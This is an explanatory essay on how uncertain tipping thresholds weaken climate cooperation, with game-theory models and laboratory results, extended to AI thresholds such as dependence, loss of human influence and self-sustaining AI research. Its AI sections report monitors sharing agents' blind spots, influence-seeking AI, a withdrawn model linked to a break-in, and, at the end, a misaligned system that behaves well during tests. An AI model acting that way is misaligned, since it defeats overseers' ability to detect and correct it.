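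Kopp and colleagues are right that an uncertain limit is a poor target for emissions, because each tenth of a degree matters both below and above it. But knowing that a system can tip helps with other decisions. Coastal planners need to prepare for the possible 3 metres of sea-level rise, because a sea wall built for the 1.5-metre average would be too low if the ice sheet collapsed. Governments that expect to overshoot a limit need to know how long they have to cool the planet, which might be centuries for Greenland but much less for coral reefs.

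## How a known or unknown threshold changes the incentive to cooperate

If every government knew exactly how much carbon dioxide would cause a disaster, fear of that disaster could be enough to hold a climate treaty together. If governments know only a wide range, each can emit a little more while raising the danger only slightly, so fear restrains them much less. When economists tested this in games with real money, groups that knew the threshold usually stayed on the safe side of it, while groups that knew only a wide range did much worse.

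### Two games with the same cuts

Suppose two countries can each make one cut in emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it $3 billion and gives each country $2 billion in benefits from slower warming. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, first with gradual harm only and then with a catastrophe that costs each country $10 billion unless both cut emissions.

| | Gradual harm only | Gradual harm and a known threshold |
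|---|---|---|
| Both cut | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one cuts | −1 for that country, 2 for the other | −11 for that country, −8 for the other |
| Neither cuts | 0 each | −10 each |

If the harm is only gradual, a country is $1 billion better off refusing to cut emissions, whatever the other country does. So both refuse and gain nothing, although each would gain $1 billion if both cut. This is a prisoners' dilemma.

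The threshold changes each country's best reply. If the other country cuts, refusing now means losing $8 billion instead of gaining $1 billion. If the other country refuses, a cut is wasted. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this a coordination game. Both cutting and both refusing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. To settle on the better outcome, in which both cut, the countries need only enough confidence in each other, which a treaty can provide.

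Now suppose nobody knows where the threshold is, and each cut lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth $0.5 billion to each country. A cut then costs the country that makes it $3 billion and returns $2.5 billion to that country, so both refuse again, even though each cut is worth $5 billion to the two together.

### A treaty that enforces itself

The economist Scott Barrett extended this reasoning to many countries in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). In his model, N identical countries each choose how much to cut emissions. Cutting q units costs a country cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Each unit that any country cuts brings every country a benefit b. If total cuts fall short of a threshold Q*, every country also loses X.

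In one of his examples there are 20 countries, b and c both equal 1, and the threshold is 600 units. Each country's share is 30 units, but a country that considered only its own gains from slower warming would cut just 1. If it did that while the others kept to the treaty, it would gain:

saved costs − lost benefits = (30²/2 − 1²/2) − (30 − 1) = 420.5

Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the catastrophe would cost the country more than 420.5. The general condition is:

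X ≥ (c/2) × (Q*/N − b/c)²

Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group even when the loss it would cause is well below the level that would stop each country from cheating. Without a threshold, the best joint plan would be for each country to cut 20 units, and going from 20 to 30 costs each a net 50. When the loss is between 50 and 420.5, all countries would be better off avoiding the catastrophe, but each would still prefer to cheat. This range exists only because cuts also reduce gradual warming. Within it, the best treaty that could hold has three members that cut 3 units each, while the other 17 countries cut 1 each. The total is 26 units, compared with 20 without a treaty and the 600 needed to avoid the catastrophe.

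Above 420.5, the treaty is self-enforcing. Barrett shows why with a simpler game by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Six players receive €40 each, and unless they contribute €120 in total, each has a 90% chance of losing whatever is left. A treaty among all six asks for €20 each. If one player withdraws, the other five can cut their combined contribution to €84. The player who left can then do no better than pay the missing €36, keeping €4 instead of the €20 they would have kept by staying. This assumes that the five can commit first, which Barrett justifies by the custom that states keep the treaties they sign. In Milinski's experiment the players could not communicate, and only five of ten groups reached €120.

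### Where the dividing line lies

Suppose the threshold in Barrett's example could be anywhere between 550 and 650 units, with equal probability. To remove all risk, each country must cut 32.5 units. The last unit costs a country 32.5 and returns 1, so skipping it saves 31.5. Skipping it also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100. The country makes the last cut only if:

X/100 ≥ 31.5, or X ≥ 3,150

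The same calculation gives the last column of this table for the two uncertain cases.

| Threshold | Loss per country that makes avoiding all risk best for the group | Loss per country that makes the treaty enforce itself |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 420.5 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |

Uncertainty about the threshold barely changes what the countries should do together, but the loss from crossing it must be much larger before they will do it. Barrett's table gives far higher figures for the two ranges, 8,703 and 9,923, but they do not follow from his formula for a country's best response. His main conclusion still holds after this correction, but his claim that even a very narrow range makes coordination about 20 times harder does not.

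Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe matters much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If a country cares only about the average loss, an equal chance of losing 100 or 900 deters it as much as a certain loss of 500, because the loss still comes all at once at a known threshold. When the threshold is unknown, each small increase in emissions adds only a little to the expected loss.

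### What groups did in the laboratory

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 40 groups of ten students in Germany. The instructions did not mention climate change. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

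Ten groups knew they needed to buy 150 chips to avoid a loss. If each player bought 15, everyone finished with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. Eight of the ten groups succeeded, and the other two failed because one player in each bought far fewer chips than promised. Ten other groups faced a loss that could be anything from €10 to €20, and all of them succeeded.

By contrast, when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss, whether or not they knew how large it would be. Sixteen had no chance of success, and the best group had a 20% chance. Yet buying 200 chips would have removed the risk and left each player with €30.

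In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg added a game without a threshold, again with ten groups of ten. Those groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the threshold was uncertain and 151 when it was known. Fear of an uncertain catastrophe increased contributions by more than half, but not to the 100 chips a group needed to have any hope of avoiding it. This is modest evidence that warnings about tipping points can encourage action, although Robert Kopp and his co-authors doubt that such warnings help.

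The theory also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. In the same game, a player who withholds an expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, for a net gain of €0.95. If the possible thresholds span w chips, withholding one chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/w. Cooperation can hold if:

15/w ≥ 0.95, or w ≤ 15.8

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared ranges on both sides of this line, with ten groups of ten people for each range.

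| Threshold, in chips | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of success, so cooperation broke down about where the theory predicted. Players beyond the line still bought some chips, although the theory predicts that they would buy none.

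The three papers' results for the known threshold and for the widest range match exactly, so they appear to come from the same 20 groups. The papers therefore provide less evidence than three separate experiments would. The line of 15.8 chips depends on the stakes. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would rise to about 158 chips, and even the widest range would allow cooperation.

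### Whether early warnings restore cooperation

Early-warning signals could in principle narrow the range of possible thresholds as the real one approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether this would happen in time to help. They recruited 240 students and staff in Australia, in groups of six. Each player had $40 and contributed $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's contributions fell short of the threshold, everyone in it lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups received an unexpected warning after the fifth round.

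| What the players knew | Average group contribution | Groups that reached $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The less precise warning made no clear difference. The more precise one clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups per version, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance.

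Even after the precise warning, only two groups contributed the $132 that would have removed all risk. Groups tended to aim for the middle of the range and left themselves little margin, although every threshold in the range was equally likely. At the middle, each player pays $20 and has an even chance of keeping $20 or $2, which averages $11. Paying $22 each would have guaranteed every player $18.

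A warning might also reveal that a threshold is closer than people had assumed, for example near 1.5°C rather than 2°C. Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people online in 150 groups of five. Players each had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 per token, and the other rules were similar. Some groups began with a threshold range of 50 to 150 tokens and learned halfway through that the threshold was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

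Only 28% of groups reached 150 tokens after the first warning and 36% after the second, which was not clearly better than the 28% of groups that faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. But the warnings did raise contributions. All the groups that received the more precise warning reached 100 tokens, compared with 80% of those that kept the original range of 50 to 150.

By the time the warning came, groups had contributed only roughly 60 tokens, so reaching the 150-token threshold would take about 90 of the 100 they could still give. The amount required was also an obstacle. Even when groups had known the 150-token threshold from the beginning, only 64% reached it, whereas every group reached a known threshold of 100.

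The payoffs help explain the difference. When the threshold is 150 tokens, a player who contributes a fair share keeps 10 if the group succeeds and 1 if it fails, while a player in a failed group who contributed nothing keeps 4. Contributing therefore makes sense only if there is more than a one in three chance that the others will do their part. With a threshold of 100 tokens, a chance of one in nine is enough. Barrett made a similar point about climate warnings, which would probably arrive when countries had to cut emissions quickly and at high cost.

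Warnings about real tipping points may be less precise than those in the games. Experts do not yet trust the statistical signals for the AMOC, and an ice sheet could pass its limit centuries before its retreat clearly speeds up.

### Temperature targets as agreed lines

Without a known physical limit, governments have agreed on temperature limits. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord described keeping warming below 2°C as the scientific view, governments raised the possibility of 1.5°C a year later in Cancún, and the Paris Agreement includes both. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) suggest that negotiators wanted a limit based on science because one chosen politically would not be credible.

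Like a known threshold, an agreed target gives governments a common goal and a way to divide up the effort. But exceeding the target does not itself trigger abrupt damage, so a government that emits a little too much risks little additional harm from the climate.

People can also change a threshold they set by agreement. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now considers it impossible to keep warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C target. UNEP instead measures progress against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This is a reasonable way to limit the damage, but people can't renegotiate a physical threshold.

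On that path, global greenhouse gas emissions fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Countries' latest pledges would reduce them by only 11% to 15%. If countries keep these pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, warming would reach 2.6°C, compared with 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. The gap between pledges and policies has narrowed, but mostly because UNEP stopped counting the United States' pledge after the country left the Paris Agreement.

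Governments aim for well below 2°C, promise less than that requires, and do less than they promise. Players facing an uncertain threshold between 100 and 200 chips did much the same, proposing 166 chips on average, pledging 158 and buying 77. But players with no threshold also fell short of their pledges, buying 49 chips after pledging about 110. Ordinary free riding would produce the same pattern when harm is gradual, so the shortfall in climate pledges is not evidence that uncertain thresholds caused it.

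Governments can punish free riding themselves. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. If a country would lose more from those restrictions than it gains by free riding, joining is its best choice as long as enough others join. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that climate treaties need similar penalties because these work even if nobody locates a tipping point.

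### From small groups to states

Uncertainty also made online players, who were 40 years old on average, less likely to reach the higher threshold, so the use of students is probably not the main weakness of these experiments. A larger difference from the real problem is that players learned the outcome minutes after they had paid, whereas Greenland's ice could take thousands of years to melt. Barrett's model treats about a century of decisions as a single choice and counts all later damage in X. A government that gives little weight to distant losses has a small X, so even a precisely known limit for Greenland might not deter it. The high success rates with known thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how states would treat slow systems.

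Unlike players in a single-round game, states can also watch what others do and respond over many years. In the ten-round game with 240 players, groups with an uncertain threshold had a 42% chance of success on average, while groups facing the widest range in the single-round games had almost no chance. The rules differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that uncertainty weakens cooperation without always destroying it.

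Inequality could make agreement harder. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and co-authors in which the software made three poor players pay the maximum for three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. Once players were free to choose, the rich still paid much less. Groups were far more likely to succeed when players could announce pledges, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference.

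The dividing line can give a rough idea of how much precision states would need. In the earlier West Antarctic example, the limit could lie anywhere in a range of about 4,440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a collapse would cost $100 trillion. A country that bears 2% of that loss faces an expected cost of only $0.45 for each extra tonne it emits. Suppose its last tonne of cuts costs $50 more than the country gains from slower gradual warming. The threat of collapse would justify that cut only if scientists could narrow the range to:

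$2 trillion ÷ $50 = 40 billion tonnes

That is less than the world emits in a year, or about 0.02°C of warming. A bloc of countries that acted together and bore 20% of the loss could tolerate a range ten times as wide, which is still less than 0.2°C.

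## AI deployment: three thresholds that gradual adoption might hide

AI spreads through a society by many separate decisions, such as a hospital buying software that reads scans, a bank letting a program approve loans, or a programmer accepting suggested code. Researchers have proposed at least three thresholds that such small steps could cross. Society might become unable to recover if its AI systems failed, institutions might stop needing people, or AI research might start to accelerate without more staff or computing power. Little data supports the arguments about society and institutions. For AI research, economists roughly estimate that the feedback from AI progress to faster research is about 60% as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

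### Accumulative and decisive risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two paths to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. A decisive risk would cause the catastrophe through one abrupt event, usually brought about by an AI system far more capable than people. Her example is a system told to make paperclips that takes over the world's resources to do so. With an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions from AI would weaken society until some trigger caused a collapse from which it could not recover.

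Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. The comparison fits the gradual part of the path she describes but not the sudden collapse at its end, because warming from carbon dioxide rises in step with total emissions. The collapse looks more like the tipping of an ocean current, and Kasirzadeh cites the 2008 assessment of climate tipping elements when she writes about critical thresholds. Her accumulative risk therefore combines damage that builds up gradually with a catastrophe that comes at a threshold.

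Tipping by chance is the closest match among the types of tipping in climate science, because a small random disturbance is enough to tip a system near its limit. Similarly, a society that had lost much of its resilience could collapse after a shock it would once have survived.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information start rioting, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario shows how separate problems could combine, but not how likely this is. Kasirzadeh doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, but suggests that experts could set them using past cases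 and regular monitoring.

She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can quickly become global, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. Connections also let unaffected places send help. For a collapse to be permanent, people would have to lose the ability to rebuild.

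### When people can no longer manage without AI

Growing dependence on AI could hide a threshold. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes the danger. Organisations hand more and more work to AI because each handover saves money or improves a service, and people lose the skills and equipment they would need to do the work themselves. If many of the systems share the same weaknesses, they can fail together. Christiano places the threshold at the point where society could no longer recover from such a correlated failure. In his account, AI systems that seek influence for themselves cause the failure, but a software fault in a few widely used models could have a similar effect.

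Suppose a country can restart its essential services after a total AI failure only if people can run at least 60% of them by hand. Today they can run 90%, but the share falls by two percentage points a year as experienced staff retire and firms scrap old procedures. After 15 years it reaches the 60% threshold. Nobody would notice, because hospitals and power stations would work as well in year 16 as in year 14. If the chance of a total failure is 1% a year, the chance of one in the 20 years after the threshold is 18%. No single purchase of AI software would have been decisive, and each would have looked sensible to the buyer.

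Nobody has measured how close any real society is to such a limit, but some data show reliance growing in software work. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people had been giving the existing models less freedom than they could handle, so reliance can grow even when the technology stays the same. Experienced users more often let the tool act without asking permission, but they also interrupt it more often.

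Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in March 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) worked more hours at Anthropic than people did for the first time. The junior share of the company's technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%. That drop matters for recovery because junior engineers are the people who would otherwise learn to do the work without AI.

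People at Anthropic also check only a tiny part of what the agents do. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Automated monitoring flags about 100,000 records of their activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Such a system can catch far more than people could by reading records at random. But if the monitors and the agents have the same blind spots, they can fail together, and Christiano's argument depends on that kind of failure.

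An AI company is not representative of the rest of the economy. Anthropic's *Economic Index Report* (2025) found that Singapore's use of Claude.ai was 4.6 times the level expected from its working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. If use of other AI products follows the same pattern, some countries would become dependent on AI long before others. Late adopters could then help early adopters after a failure, at least until they too had lost the ability to manage without AI.

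Early failures might also prevent the dangerous level of dependence. If an AI outage closes a hospital for a day, its managers have reason to keep paper records and trained staff, and regulators can require both. This objection is serious because people already depend on electricity and have learned to restart a power grid after a blackout. However, people mainly learn from small outages how to prepare for other small outages. A hospital that plans to send patients to its neighbour can cope if its own system fails, but not if the neighbour's fails on the same day. Christiano's limit is therefore plausible where many organisations use the same few models and count on each other for backup. Regular drills without AI would show how much people can still do, so this limit is easier to look for than an ice sheet's.

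### When institutions no longer need people

AI could leave people with less power even if it never failed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who are willing to follow orders. If AI can fill most of these roles more cheaply, firms and states have less reason to keep people satisfied. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such dangers as systemic because they can arise even when no single AI system behaves badly.

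The threshold in this argument is the point at which people have lost too much influence to win it back. A strike shows how it might arise. Suppose people and AI together produce a country's output, and people can withhold their share by striking. Meeting their demands would cost the government 20% of output. The government does better to give in while people produce more than 20%, and to refuse once they produce less. Its best choice is the same whether people produce 90% or just over 20%, so its behaviour would give no warning that the threshold was near.

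But people make many demands, and some cost more to meet than others. If the costs are spread evenly, people lose their bargaining power over one demand at a time, and their influence declines smoothly. Coral loss is similarly smooth worldwide because reefs have different heat limits. A collapse requires one loss to cause others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would happen, because those who gain economic power can use it to change laws and shape public opinion, which makes the next loss easier to impose. If a government takes away the right to strike, for example, people lose a way to defend their other rights.

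States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test. Some political scientists argue that rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes are less accountable to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests strong institutions can outlast the economic need for people's cooperation, at least for several decades. It doesn't settle the matter for AI, because an oil state still needs people to run its offices, courts and police.

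Another reason for doubt is that democracies spend heavily on children and pensioners, who produce little of a country's output. But these groups can rely on relatives and fellow voters who have bargaining power. If almost everyone's labour lost its value, few people would still have that power to use on behalf of the rest.

The data so far show little loss of economic power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This is strong evidence against the idea that institutions can already do without people. It is weaker evidence about the future, because employers in the strike example would also report few changes for most of the decline.

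### When AI research sustains its own acceleration

AI systems already help researchers build better AI systems, which can then help more. Whether this process runs away depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose researchers make one unit of progress on their own, and each unit of progress lets AI contribute f further units. The total is:

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f), if f is below 1

At f = 0.5 the total is 2, and at f = 0.9 it is 10. When f is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The reef calculation, in which each loss causes k further losses, works the same way.

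| Feedback f | Total after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 11 | 31 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 19 | 182 | no limit |

The total doesn't jump when f reaches 1. After three rounds, feedback of 0.9 gives a total of 3.4 and feedback of 1.1 gives 4.6, which would be hard to tell apart with rough measurements. After 30 rounds, the totals are about 10 and 182. The final total also becomes sensitive to f well before f reaches 1. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a unit to it, while raising f from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five.

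Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the feedback by multiplying three quantities: how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort a more capable AI adds, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed, which requires a product above 1.

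They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Their estimates are about 1 for the return on research effort and 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms on capability. This leaves the effect of capability on research effort:

1 × 6.5 × (gain in research effort per index point) > 1

The gain must therefore exceed about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive.

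Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is about three-fifths of 15%, so f is roughly 0.6. If f stayed there, the feedback would eventually make progress about two and a half times as fast as without AI's help, but it would not run away.

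This figure is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and faster programming accelerates only part of research. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, not the model whose score they used.

However, the estimate could be too low for the current feedback, because Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. If the whole fourfold improvement had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the gain would have been about 19% per point, which is above the limit. A two-year average can therefore fall below the limit even if the latest models have already passed it.

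### What could stop the acceleration

Self-sustaining acceleration may not last. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can also improve the step that holds it back.

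Computing power could be one of these limits. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Some improvements to algorithms also help only in larger models. If AI produced ideas ten times as fast but the supply of chips stayed fixed, researchers would have to wait to test many of them. The supply may also meet political resistance. Opposition from residents led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

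The need for human input is another limit on the feedback today. Agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for it, so without the wait they could do up to five times as much in the same time. This gives companies a strong reason to remove people from the process. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company that relaxed such reviews would speed up its research but know less about what its systems were doing.

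The feedback might also stay inside the laboratories. AI could become very good at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving as quickly at work that requires judgement. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. There would be few signs of it in the rest of the economy, so modest economic effects are not evidence that AI research has stayed below its limit.

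This path also combines the two kinds of risk that Kasirzadeh distinguishes, accumulative and decisive. The feedback would build up through thousands of small improvements, as in accumulative risk. But if it produced a system far more capable than people, the result could be a single abrupt catastrophe, which is how she defines decisive risk.

### The evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. By Anthropic's definition, an AI leads a task when it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

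The index has clear weaknesses. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude models then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and other Claude models rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the figure is too high. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as rating error unless the errors also grew over time.

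The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If the tasks that Claude leads had taken up 26% of working time and now took none, and everything else went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people must supervise the tasks it does lead.

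METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how fast Anthropic was progressing. Its researchers interviewed staff and had access to Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models from August to October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that they concluded Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research and found that growth in computing power did not explain it.

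If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made research about 1.8 times as fast. A stable feedback would produce that speedup if f ≈ 0.44, since 1/(1 − 0.44) ≈ 1.8. METR's full range gives values of f from about 0.2 to 0.6. These values assume that the feedback has already had its full effect. If f were above 1, research would also reach twice its original speed at some point as it accelerated, so whether Anthropic is above or below that limit cannot be inferred from a doubling alone.

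METR's findings are the best outside evidence so far, but other researchers can't check most of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to avoid speeding up competitors. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be advancing quickly.

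METR added that its index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Its findings are also not fully independent support for the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, because Cunningham works at METR and both calculations depend on information from Anthropic.

Data on the whole industry show no comparable change. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces the capabilities index, finds that the best available score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so progress did speed up, but Epoch attributes this to a new type of model rather than to automated research. The steady industry trend is consistent with a faster pace at Anthropic, because Epoch tracks the best score from any company, while METR also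 saw results from models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence in the spring of 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration to have begun. METR's later assessment weakens this view for Anthropic, though the lower end of its range, 1.3 times, would still be a modest change. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. The feedback table shows why, since values just below and just above the limit look much the same at first.

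### Why adoption could be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption by organisations. Adoption takes longest because people have to change how they work, and regulators and managers move carefully where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity is their main historical comparison. Factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned buildings and production lines around electric motors, which took about 40 years.

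The data on firms support them so far. The executives in the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues reported almost no effects to date and expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. Anthropic likewise found in its reports on Claude's use that people still used it mostly for a small set of tasks, many of them in coding. However, productivity is an imperfect measure of dependence. A firm that replaces ten clerks with software at the same total cost gains no productivity, but it could struggle to operate if the software failed.

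Slow adoption in the wider economy is also weak evidence that AI laboratories will be slow to automate their own research. Anthropic can give its staff a new model within days, and its programmers don't need a regulator's approval to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that hospitals and factories will adopt AI slowly, even if AI laboratories automate their work within a few years.

How much protection slow adoption offers depends on the kind of threshold. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI eliminates jobs too quickly for workers to retrain. Slower adoption could prevent that harm altogether, just as slower warming kept the Atlantic circulation stable in the simulations by van Westen's group. People could also lose the skills they would need if AI failed, and that loss depends more on how much work they hand over than on how fast they do it. Slow adoption would only postpone that loss unless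 people used the time to maintain those skills.

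## Where the comparison between climate and AI holds and where it fails

In both climate change and AI, many small decisions could add up to an abrupt change that nobody chose. The danger from AI is harder to measure, because it has no agreed unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. It may be easier to reverse, since people could in principle switch AI off within days, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. It may also be harder to see coming, because an AI system, unlike an ice sheet, might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

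### Carbon has a unit and AI does not

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whatever its source, so a carbon budget can be a single number. Researchers can count AI users, chips or words of output, but these totals don't measure how the AI is used. One copy of a model that runs a country's power grid matters more to that country's safety than a thousand copies that write advertisements.

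OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes a partial substitute, which is to base shared limits on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower values mean better predictions. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) lists OpenAI's scores as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Perplexity in the usual sense cannot fall below 1, so these figures must use some other scale.

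Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the score doesn't directly track the tasks people care about. Reasoning techniques can also make a model more capable without changing its score. Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how much a society depends on AI.

### What people can switch off

A developer can withdraw an AI model far faster than anyone can remove carbon dioxide from the air, but it can still take days, even if the model was never released. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked one of its unreleased models to a break-in at another company and had to withdraw it. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It then found one more version, the last known, which it stopped on 29 July, nine days after making the link.

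An AI system becomes harder to withdraw after release. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies on other people's computers. Customers may also resist a shutdown because they no longer have another way to do the work it does.

Such dependence produces a kind of hysteresis. Suppose a firm replaces its staff once software costs less than their wages of $1 million a year. If rehiring and retraining would cost another $400,000, and the firm looks only one year ahead, it will return to human staff only when the software costs more than $1.4 million a year. Between those two prices, the firm keeps whichever it already has.

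People can move some AI thresholds, whereas the threshold for Greenland's ice sheet depends on physics. For example, a country can withstand more AI failures if it keeps trained staff who practise working without the software.

### A system that can respond to a test

Early-warning methods for the climate assume that the system does not react to measurement. But a misaligned AI system, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, might behave well until it could act on those aims safely.

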